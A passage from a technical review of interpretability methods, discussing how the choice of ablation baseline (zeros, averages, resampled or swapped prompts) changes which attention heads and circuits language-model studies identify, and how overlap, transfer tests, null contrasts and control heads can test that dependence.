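The mean-ablation test in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* fits this prediction. Zero and mean ablation had nearly identical effects in the five models whose average activations were close to zero. The correlation between their effects was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, where the averages were often far from zero.

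Ablating a fixed set of heads with zeros or averages can also have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, compared with about 6% for five random heads. But the study selected its heads using zeros, so this doesn't show that selecting them using averages would have produced the same five.

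The choice of baseline matters more for finding backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated GPT-2 small's heads one at a time and tested how well the effects distinguished the known backup heads from the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, replacing activations with zeros scored 0.603, with resampled activations 0.691, and with averages 0.753. The study's own method, which compares a head's effect before and after ablating other heads, gave a stable ranking across baselines. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from testing heads only while the rest of the model is intact.

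Even two experiments described as "zeroing a head" can give different results. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared two versions on GPT-2 small. One set a head's output to zero before the attention layer mixed the heads together, and the other zeroed a slice of the same size after the mixing. The second version, which Huang found in existing code, does not remove any particular head, because each number in the mixed output contains contributions from every head. On a task that involved copying a word from earlier in the text, the effects of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap.

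In the correct version, four of the top five heads were in the first two layers. None were among the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit, although induction heads are known for copying repeated sequences. Zeroing the five heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.41 on the copying task and about 0.27 on arithmetic. Zero ablation may therefore have found heads that many tasks depend on. Backup heads could also have hidden the induction heads, and Huang did not repeat the test with an average baseline.

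### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

The same problem affects tests of whole circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test.

Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, with a median well over 100%.
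- Using resampled activations instead of averages lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating the heads outside the circuit at every position, and ignoring the positions specified for the circuit's own heads, also lowered it.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit assigned a higher logit to the wrong name than to the correct one. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging the logit differences first. On individual prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

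To find out whether one method was correct, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of these calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections gives an attention head only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which erases the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact because positions are the same for every input.

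Earlier researchers had tested three resampling-based search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, which they treated as the right answer, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly. Each circuit is correct for a different definition of the task, depending on whether keeping track of position counts as part of it.

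Newer studies find that circuits in trained models also depend on the baseline. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used activations from swapped prompts to find circuits for completing Python documentation. When averages replaced those activations, accuracy fell to 0.00 for a 64-connection circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-3B. A 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

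One reason for such failures is that patching leaves in place any information the swapped prompts share, so a circuit can use that information without including the components that supply it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives the example of paired programs that use the same variable name. Patching between them completely misses the part of the model that copies the name. Mean ablation removes the shared information by averaging over programs with many different names, and the paper reports that it gives much more complete circuits.

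Zero ablation can make the wrong heads look sufficient. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) zeroed every head in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, except those in a comparison group called "Near-zero". The model kept 43.9% of its accuracy, yet zeroing only the heads in that group lowered accuracy by 3.8%. The study suggests that redundancy, or the removal of heads that interfere with the answer, can raise faithfulness under zero ablation.

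### Present practice and the MIB benchmark

Recent studies use different baselines. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros for its main experiments and repeats them with averages, while *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* uses averages first and zeros as a check. *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, supplies a fixed swapped prompt for each input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows this convention for every method it compares on the benchmark.

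*MIB* also tests how the baseline used to find a circuit affects the circuit's score. The table shows results for one search method, a fast approximation to patching each connection. In the first three rows, the score is the gap between the circuit's faithfulness and perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. In the last row, the model was trained to contain a known circuit, and the score is how well the method identifies that circuit's connections, so higher is better.

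| Test | Mean | Swapped prompt | Optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Known circuit | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Swapped prompts perform best on the first three tests, by a wide margin in GPT-2 small. The benchmark's creators expected this, because the evaluation also replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from swapped prompts. Swapped prompts perform worst on the known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on a replacement value, but the differences there are small and come from a single model, and another search method reached 0.81 with swapped prompts. The optimal constants may also be at a disadvantage, since the researchers learned them before the search instead of adjusting them to each circuit, as Li and Janson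 recommend.

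## If two baselines select different components, does the model use different mechanisms?

The model usually doesn't use different mechanisms. The same model does the same calculation on the same target prompts, whichever baseline a researcher compares it with. A new baseline only changes which parts of that calculation stand out. The main exception is an intervention that changes the calculation, as when knocking out GPT-2 small's name-movers brings in the backup heads. A difference in mechanism is more plausible when the target prompts change too, which often happens because a new kind of corrupted prompt may need a new kind of clean prompt.

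### Four explanations for a changed list

Suppose a researcher finds one circuit with one baseline and another circuit with a second baseline, and the two have only about half their connections in common. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **The baselines change different properties.** In indirect-object prompts, renaming everyone reveals heads that copy names, while swapping the first two names reveals heads that track positions.
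- **The model has redundant routes.** If either of two heads can deliver the same information, a search for a small circuit will drop one of them, and a slight change in the baseline can decide which.
- **The selection is noisy.** *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes how this happens. A connection's importance varies from input to input, researchers average it over a limited number of inputs, and a hard cutoff then turns small fluctuations into different circuits.
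- **The model computes the answer differently in the two cases.**

All four lower the Jaccard overlap, so the overlap cannot be used to distinguish them. Suppose a circuit has 100 connections. Sixty of them score far above the cutoff and appear in every run, and the other 40 are drawn roughly at random from 200 connections with nearly equal scores. Two runs with the same baseline would share about 68 of 132 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.52, even though the mechanism is the same.

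A high overlap can mislead too. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 95 have an overlap of 0.90. But if one of them lacks the only connection that carries the answer to the output, it will fail.

A *transfer test* checks whether a circuit found with one baseline also works with the other. The researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the other baseline. If the circuit works about as well as the one found with that baseline, the connections that differ are probably interchangeable. Repeating the search with the same baseline on new inputs shows how much of the difference is noise. The table gives the pattern each explanation would normally produce.

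| Explanation | Overlap between repeated runs with one baseline | Transfer between baselines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different properties | high | fails in at least one direction |
| Redundant routes | high or low | succeeds |
| Noisy selection | low | succeeds |
| Different computation | high | fails in at least one direction |

A failed transfer therefore doesn't establish that the model uses a different computation. The circuit may only lack components for information that its own baseline left in place, as the Python-documentation circuits probably did. The direction of the failure can help distinguish these cases. A circuit found by changing all three names in an indirect-object prompt should still work when the baseline changes only one, because that baseline leaves more information in place. A circuit found by changing one name is more likely to fail when the baseline changes all three.

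### How well does overlap predict transfer?

Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits transfer between versions of the same task. They used indirect-object prompts, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and recalling which object is in which box. For each pair of versions, they found a circuit on each version and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as a failure only if faithfulness dropped by more than sampling noise could explain. The table gives the results for 136 pairs in three models.

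| Transfer succeeds in | Pairs | Median Jaccard overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| One direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

An overlap of about 0.55 is equally typical of pairs that transfer fully and pairs that transfer only one way. The *CircuitSteer* experiments and Hanna and colleagues' comparison of formal and functional tasks showed the same mismatch between overlap and transfer.

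Overlap is more informative among closely related prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. The overlap between circuits fell steadily as the positions got further apart, from at least 0.60 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

A circuit that passes a transfer test may still contain more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues then searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, and 28% with both, so the search had apparently combined two mechanisms.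 A circuit found by averaging over several baselines could likewise pass every transfer test because it contains more than one mechanism.

Transfer tests also have the weaknesses of faithfulness scores, so small differences in transfer scores are weak evidence. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same search method and found that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes performs worse on held-out data. In one set of such pairs, with zeros as the replacement value, the more faithful circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse. Both the frequency of these misrankings and the size of the performance gap varied with the replacement value.

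### Two accurate circuits that share 4% of their connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits without changing the task, the model or the baseline. After finding a circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96 (a Jaccard overlap of 0.041), about twice what two random circuits of these sizes would share. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit still ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt.

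Very low overlap can therefore occur even when the baseline stays the same. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the model normally runs several distinct mechanisms for the task in parallel, but their evidence for this is weaker. Removing either circuit from the model lowers accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections are still in place. If the other circuit were a fully independent route, it should have still produced the right answer, unless the model's remaining connections interfered with it.

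Their smallest circuit is another reason for caution. Its three connections run from the embeddings through the first MLP layer and the attention head L10H7 to the output, and it chooses the correct name 86.7% of the time. But L10H7 is a negative name-mover, which normally makes the correct answer less likely.

A likely explanation is that the circuit keeps the input that determines what the head copies but sets to zero the inputs that determine where it attends. The head then attends equally to every position. Since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head suppresses "John" about twice as much, and "Mary" scores higher. If this is right, zero ablation has created a way of answering that the intact model doesn't use.

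Chen and colleagues also tried two baselines with *ACDC*, an automated search that removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. With the same threshold, the circuits averaged 353 connections when ACDC replaced the removed connections with activations from corrupted prompts, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros. Runs with the same baseline differed only in the order in which ACDC examined the heads within a layer, but their circuits still varied widely. Only 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one run with corrupted prompts appeared in all of them. With zeros, only 302 of 6,951 did. Comparing one circuit from each baseline would therefore mix the effect of the baseline with that of this arbitrary order.

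### Four ways to corrupt a repeated protein segment

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) tests a change of baseline more directly, using ESM-3, a transformer trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. A protein often contains the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations. The model had to fill in an amino acid hidden in one copy, and it relied largely on the other copy to do so.

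They compared four ways of corrupting that other copy:

- replacing every amino acid with the most similar alternative
- replacing half of them with the least similar alternatives
- shuffling their order
- hiding all of them

The researchers measured similarity with BLOSUM62, a table of how readily evolution substitutes one amino acid for another. As a control, they applied the same corruptions to a segment outside the repeat, at the same distance from the copy with the hidden amino acid. This did much less harm, so corruptions inside the repeat did harm mainly by breaking it.

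For each corruption, Pomerants and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads and MLP layers that kept 85% of the model's performance. These circuits differed in size. For repeats with mutations, replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuit, and the larger circuits contained most of its components. The circuits were also comparably faithful when the replacement activations came from a different corruption, so most of the extra components in the larger circuits were probably unnecessary. The researchers conclude that the choice of corruption affects a circuit's size more than the mechanism it captures.

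They then checked individual neurons. The search with a shuffled segment recovered 83.29% of the neurons found with similar substitutes, and 73.5% of the neurons they had matched to biological concepts, such as a group of chemically similar amino acids. The second figure matters because some of those concepts came from BLOSUM62, which they had also used to create the original corruption.

Some neurons are probably missing because of noise. Across five random samples with similar substitutes, 9,461 neurons appeared in at least one circuit, but only 3,394 appeared in at least four. Heads were much more stable, with 149 of 180 appearing in at least four. Another five samples with the *same* corruption would show how far 83.29% falls below the best recovery rate one could expect. The figure also measures recovery in only one direction, so it doesn't show how many neurons appeared only with the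 shuffled segment.

All four corruptions destroy the match between the two copies. Their agreement suggests that how a baseline removes a given property may matter little. It doesn't show that baselines that remove different properties would agree, and in indirect-object prompts they often don't.

When the input to ESM-3 changed, circuits transferred fully in only one direction. The circuit for repeats with mutations also worked on exact repeats, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully recover performance on repeats with mutations, despite a high overlap.

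### Circuits for common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varies the input, not the kind of baseline. It is still relevant because noise and redundant routes affect a circuit search in the same way whether the input or the baseline changes.

In the word-copying task, the model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and should output the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the second occurrence of the five words. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixes the bands. They used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models for three samples per condition, or 75 circuits in total.

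One study tested whether the differences between circuits matter. It started with the connections found in all five conditions, then added those found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the others.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain in own condition (points) | Gain in other conditions (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
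| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare and common words overlap by 0.366, almost as much as two circuits for words of the same frequency (0.385), so the low overlap is weak evidence of specialization. The connections that seem specific to one condition also help the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own, while adding the same number of random connections raises accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

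Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections that appeared in all five recovered 71% in Pythia-70M and only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Redundant routes could explain this, because if each circuit includes a different route, the intersection of the circuits may include none of them.

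In a further test that did not depend on the circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This shows that the bands represent the answer in the same format. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because the test worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer.

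Circuits still have a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, in their own condition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to the replacement activations, because the advantage disappears when zeros are used instead. But with zeros, accuracy in the three largest models is near 0%, so an advantage could hardly appear. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. The models may therefore still process rare and common words slightly differently, and the apparent size of that difference depends on the baseline used in the transfer test.

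### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The result also depends on which connections the test keeps. In *edge-level* evaluation, only the selected connections carry clean activations. In *source-level* evaluation, selecting one connection from a component keeps all its outgoing connections clean. For example, if a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, all 50 carry clean activations.

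For the connections shared by all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, source-level evaluation gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher than edge-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation also makes transfer tests too easy, because it treats two circuits as identical if they use the same heads, even when they select completely different connections from those heads. Each circuit will then appear to transfer perfectly to the other's condition.

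### Could the transfer test detect a real difference?

To check that transfer can fail when mechanisms differ, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a *positive control*, a case where the researchers had good reason to expect different mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a token from the prompt if the prompt began with one cue, and ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorized answer if it began with another.

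Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating all the attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating all the MLP layers there did the reverse. These ablations came before the search for circuits.

The same search and transfer tests then detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211 and averaged 58% accuracy on the other rule, compared with 50% for guessing between the two possible answers. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

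This makes it unlikely that the copying result came from a test that can't detect anything. However, these models used almost completely separate parts for the two rules, and a pretrained model's mechanisms might differ more subtly. For example, it could use the same connection at different word positions, which these circuits don't distinguish.

The researchers also repeated the main experiment with subject-verb agreement. Connections specific to one frequency band again helped in the other bands nearly as much as in their own, with a transfer of 94% to 99% across the five models. The advantage for a circuit's own band was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M, where it was 1.9 points.

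### Nearly disjoint circuits for different sentence structures

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reach a very different conclusion in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts, covering 15 sentence structures, in which GPT-2 small has to choose between singular and plural verbs. The circuits fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost nothing with those in the other group.

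Wu, Tonin and Cevher take this as evidence that the model processes different sentence structures with different circuits. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

Noise is a less plausible explanation for their result than for the differences between frequency bands, because circuits within a group agree so well. But low overlap between the groups doesn't show that the circuits do different things. They tested transfer on only one pair of prompts, whose circuits had an overlap of 0.126, and reported it in an appendix. The table gives the probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

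| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The transfer largely succeeds for the first prompt and fails for the second. Wu, Tonin and Cevher interpret the negative value as the borrowed circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction. A simpler possibility is that the value comes from the activations outside the circuit, which are taken from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents". That prompt calls for the other verb form, so even a circuit that did nothing would probably produce a negative value. Transfer in one direction for one pair of prompts is also compatible with what Rai and colleagues found for most of their pairs.

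The baseline changes along with the sentence structure. In six of the 15 structures, the corrupted prompt changes the last word, as in "parent" and "parents". In the other nine, it changes an earlier noun, as in "senators" and "senator". The model can use information already at the last position when the last word determines the verb, but attention heads have to move that information forward when an earlier noun does. This could produce two groups of circuits with little overlap. The difference in computation would be real, but the position of the relevant noun would explain it better than sentence structure in general. Comparing only structures in which the corrupted prompt changes the same position would help separate the effect of sentence structure from the effect of position.

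Neither the token-frequency study nor the sentence-structure study isolates the effect of the baseline, because in both, the corrupted prompts changed along with the clean ones. A caution about overlap still carries over to baselines. The same search can return very different connections for the same kind of input, so low overlap between two baselines is notable only if it is clearly below the overlap between repeated runs.

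A circuit that copies rare and common words equally well can still fail when the replacement activations change. For example, the connections shared by all five frequency conditions recovered 53% of circuit performance in Pythia-410M and 45% in Pythia-1B when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but almost none when the replacements were average activations.

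## How can a researcher choose a baseline and test whether a result depends on it?

No baseline suits every claim, so the choice should start from the claim. To find out whether the result depends on that choice, a researcher needs more than one baseline and a way of judging them that doesn't change once the results are in. A workable order is:

1. State the claim as a difference between two conditions. "This head detects repeated names", for example, becomes "this head attends more to an earlier name when the current name repeats it than when it doesn't".
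2. List everything else that differs between the conditions, such as length, tokenization and the position of each word.
3. Choose one narrow baseline for exploration and a wider set for confirmation.
4. Fix the score, the threshold and the predicted result for each baseline.
5. Select components on one set of items and measure their effects on another.
6. Report the results for every baseline, including those that found nothing.

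### Exploring narrowly and confirming widely

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploration because they help narrow down what each component tracks. Small changes also raise the sensitivity of denoising, which is usually low, and lower the sensitivity of noising, which is usually high. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary every property in the hypothesis.

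The wider set matters because a narrow baseline can hide a whole class of components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The induction head L5H5 ranks second under a baseline designed to isolate the detection of repeated names. Under a symmetric exchange of names, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 on one measure of effect. Zhang and Nanda detected L5H5 after swapping a name, but they used a different measure, so the confirmation stage may need to vary the measure too.

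### Corruptions that change the answer and corruptions that keep it

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. The library can generate the corrupted half of a prompt pair, and it makes a similar division between types of corruption. For discovery, it uses *answer-changing* corruptions, which replace a named entity or another single word, or reverse who does what to whom. For testing robustness, it adds *answer-preserving* corruptions, which paraphrase the prompt or insert an irrelevant sentence.

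In the robustness test, the researcher divides the circuit's score on each kind of corrupted data by its original score. A ratio well below 1 for paraphrases suggests that the circuit depends on the wording. A low ratio for a new answer-changing corruption suggests that the circuit depends on the contrast used to find it.

In an answer-preserving pair, the output that a component search is meant to explain hardly differs between the two prompts, so the search has almost no difference to attribute to any component. CircuitKIT detects such pairs and logs a warning, or stops with an error in its stricter mode. It also marks a normalized score as invalid if the clean and corrupted runs score almost the same or in the wrong order. Before a search begins, it can grade a dataset green, yellow or red, based on checks such as whether the paired prompts have equal numbers of tokens and whether the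 model usually answers correctly.

These checks catch a common mistake, but a pair can be useful even when the correct answer stays the same. Swapping the first two names in an indirect-object prompt leaves "Mary" as the correct answer, yet Wang and colleagues used that swap to show that the S-inhibition heads carry a position signal. A researcher who searched only with corruptions that change the answer would miss this contrast.

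### Decisions to make before seeing the results

The threshold used to select units can determine how specific they look. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablating the top 0.5% of units lowered accuracy by 5.34 points, 5.5 times as much as ablating random units. For the top 5%, the ratio was 1.2. A researcher who tried both thresholds and reported only one could make the same ranking look highly or barely specific.

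*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, shows a drawback of keeping to a plan. The researchers committed in advance to testing layers 55 and 58 of Gemma-3-27B, but new data later showed the strongest effects at layers 58 and 60. They still scored the original layers, recorded four near-misses, and reported the stronger effects separately.

Selection and evaluation items should also differ in more than their wording. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied why Pythia models go through an early training phase of preferring the repeated name in indirect-object prompts. They selected attention heads on one set of prompts and ranked them on a second. They then divided the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups, one for computing average activations and the other for measuring effects. A random split of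 prompts would have put the same names and templates in both groups.

Testing on new examples can't correct every bias in the selection. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), the researchers chose a layer and a head from at most 25 examples and then tested them on larger sets. They point out that these tests don't validate the choice of layer, because a different initial screen might have picked another one. A second family of tasks did lead to a different layer.

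Reporting every baseline matters most when the results fall on different sides of a meaningful threshold, such as chance. At the low point of the early phase, Pythia-2.8B chose the correct name over the repeated one only 29.7% of the time. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of its early MLP layers with those from prompts without a repeated name, and accuracy rose to 60.3%. When they used averages instead, it rose to 46.7%, still below chance. Whether the replacement appears to reverse the model's preference therefore depends on the baseline.

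*Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims should state their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For a baseline, the main assumption is usually that it removes the property the claim is about and nothing else that matters.

### A contrast with nothing to find

In a *null contrast*, the researcher runs the whole selection procedure on two random halves of the same condition. A rule that selects the top 1% of components will still select some, but their scores should be close to zero on new items. With a 5% significance threshold, about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads should pass by chance.

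If many more pass, or if their scores stay high on new items, the procedure is at fault. Selection and evaluation may have shared items, or the significance test may have treated prompts from one template as independent. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) requires some results from control models to fall within two standard deviations of the null average before anyone interprets the main result. The researchers adopted this rule after a leak in their pipeline produced falsely significant results.

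In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used a stricter version. They gave Pythia-410M long sequences of two symbols and looked for heads that carry the effect of one symbol's count on the model's preference between two answers. For one ordering of the symbols, they repeated the entire search 99 times, each time shuffling the labels that mark which prompt in each pair had the higher count. The real search had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest that 99 shuffles can give. Repeating the entire search matters because picking the best of many sets of heads will turn up an impressive one even in shuffled data.

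Passing a null contrast shows that the selected components respond to some real difference between the conditions, but not which difference, because a confound such as tokenization is the same in both halves.

### The smallest score across baselines

A researcher can score a component against each baseline that removes the property in the claim, then take the smallest score. This minimum is high only if the component scores well against all of those baselines. If it is near zero, at least one baseline accounts for the component's apparent selectivity, and the claim has to be narrower. Baselines that keep the property don't belong in the minimum, because the claim predicts a low score against them. Adding noisy baselines also tends to lower the minimum, so each one needs enough items to limit the noise.

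Li and colleagues applied this rule to eight ways of replacing the selected heads' outputs. They measured how much of the symbol-count effect disappeared, on a scale where 1 means all of it. For the four orderings of the symbols, the smallest values across the eight replacements were 0.81, 0.52, 0.80 and 0.71. The heads therefore account for at least half of the effect whichever of the eight replacements is used. All four values are below the search procedure's target of 0.85, so a claim that the heads account for at least 85% of the effect would depend on the replacement.

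### Rank correlation between baselines

A researcher can also rank all the components under two baselines and correlate the rankings. The correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how well two rankings made with the same baseline correlate when the second uses new data.

Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, measured this for an intervention that removes one direction from a head's output. They ranked the heads by how much the intervention changed the model's prediction error on each of two sets of 64 documents. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and only 0.42 in Pythia-160M. If r_A and r_B are these correlations for baselines A and B, noise limits the correlation between the baselines to about:

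√(r_A × r_B)

If both baselines had the reliability found in Pythia-160M, noise would limit the correlation between their head rankings to 0.42, so an observed correlation of 0.40 would be no evidence that they disagree. With GPT-2's reliability, the limit would be 0.80, and the same correlation would suggest that the baselines rank the heads differently. These limits apply to scores computed from half the data. Using all the data reduces the noise, and the Spearman-Brown correction would raise the 0.42 limit to about 0.59.

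Noise can also be almost negligible. When Huang zeroed whole heads in GPT-2 small, the head rankings from two sets of 100 copying prompts had a correlation of 0.974.

Rankings from different baselines may be highly correlated only because the baselines remove the same information. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) corrupted text for sentiment classification with "neutral", "blank", "abc" or a mask token. The four fillers gave highly correlated rankings of connections, but all of them erase the original word. Stable rankings can also be wrong. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared methods for selecting neurons, and the one with the most stable ranking was the least accurate at identifying which neurons affect the output.

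### Control components are a second baseline

Ablating any group of heads may impair the model, so researchers compare the effect of ablating the selected heads with that of ablating control heads. This is another subtraction, which removes any effect the two groups share.

| Control heads | What the comparison removes | What it could mean if the selected heads do no better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| random heads from the whole model | damage from losing that many heads | the selected heads are unimportant, or others can replace them |
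| random heads from the same layers | the general importance of those layers | the effect comes from the layers |
| heads with similar attention and output | the effect of those features | the features explain the result, or the controls do the same job |

A tightly matched control group can therefore hide a real function, just as a tightly matched prompt can.

Huang compared the five heads selected on the copying task with random heads and with random heads from the same layers. The selected heads' average effect on the log-probability of the right answer was 0.41, compared with 0.029 and 0.051 for the two controls. None of the 1,000 random sets did as much damage as the selected heads. But when Huang subtracted the damage to arithmetic, the selected heads' advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.078), and it was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). The random controls showed that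 the selected heads were unusually important, but Huang needed a control task such as arithmetic to test whether they were important for copying in particular.

Li and colleagues selected eight heads using the symbol sequences and ablated them while the model judged which of two states was supported by more written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Ablating heads selected using the written reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads might help weigh the evidence or just help produce a yes-or-no answer. Either role could explain why ablating them lowered accuracy much more than ablating random heads.

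### Copying heads

Dahiya and Blondin used a much more closely matched baseline. They selected 21 heads that seemed to promote the repeated name in the released Pythia-160M model, at the point in training when the model most often preferred that name. They replaced these heads' outputs with their averages over prompts in which no name repeats, and measured how much the logit difference moved towards the correct name.

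They built 200 control sets from other heads in the same layers and matched them on six features, including attention to each name, output size and how strongly the output favours the repeated name. Replacing the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing a control set changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056.

The separation was much weaker in a separately trained 160M model. The selected heads had an effect of +0.319, and the best control set reached +0.316. On a stricter measure, which also requires the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, at least one control set did better than the selected heads (+0.250 against +0.240).

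For the main measure, both models have a p-value of 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 control sets. The p-values alone don't show whether the gap between the measured effect and the control effects is wide or almost zero, so the range of control effects is worth reporting as well.

The gap in the released model is partly a result of the selection. All 21 heads that passed the initial screen entered the selected set, so every control head had failed it. To pass, a head had to make the correct name more likely and increase that name's lead over the other names when it alone was replaced. The comparison shows that the selected heads' advantage holds on new prompts and that the six features don't explain it, but not how these heads would compare with others that also pass such a screen.

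### Syntax heads

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tests four heads in GPT-2 small that tend to attend from a verb to its subject. Earlier researchers had selected these heads based on their attention patterns, without measuring whether the heads affect the model's output.

The test used 48 sentences like "The flower by the bed is", which could continue with "blooming" if the subject is "flower" or "made" if it is "bed". Timkey and Linzen scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 matches its behaviour on "The flower is" and 0 matches its behaviour on "The bed is". When they forced the four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the correct noun as the subject.

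They then forced 500 random sets of four other heads to attend to one noun or the other, and resampled the sets and sentences 100,000 times. The random heads changed the preference between the two continuations more than the syntax heads did in 12.32% of samples. On a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, the random heads had a larger effect in 3.46% of samples.

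With a 5% cutoff, only the second measure supports a special role for the syntax heads. Dividing the cutoff between the two measures would lower it to 2.5% for each, and neither would pass. The random heads also came from the whole model, while the syntax heads are in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the comparison doesn't separate the heads' function from their depth.

Dahiya and Blondin selected the copying heads by the effect of replacing them, which gave those heads an advantage in this kind of test. A test against control heads is more informative for heads selected from recorded attention, because they were not screened this way.

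### Testing the claim "this head detects repeated names"

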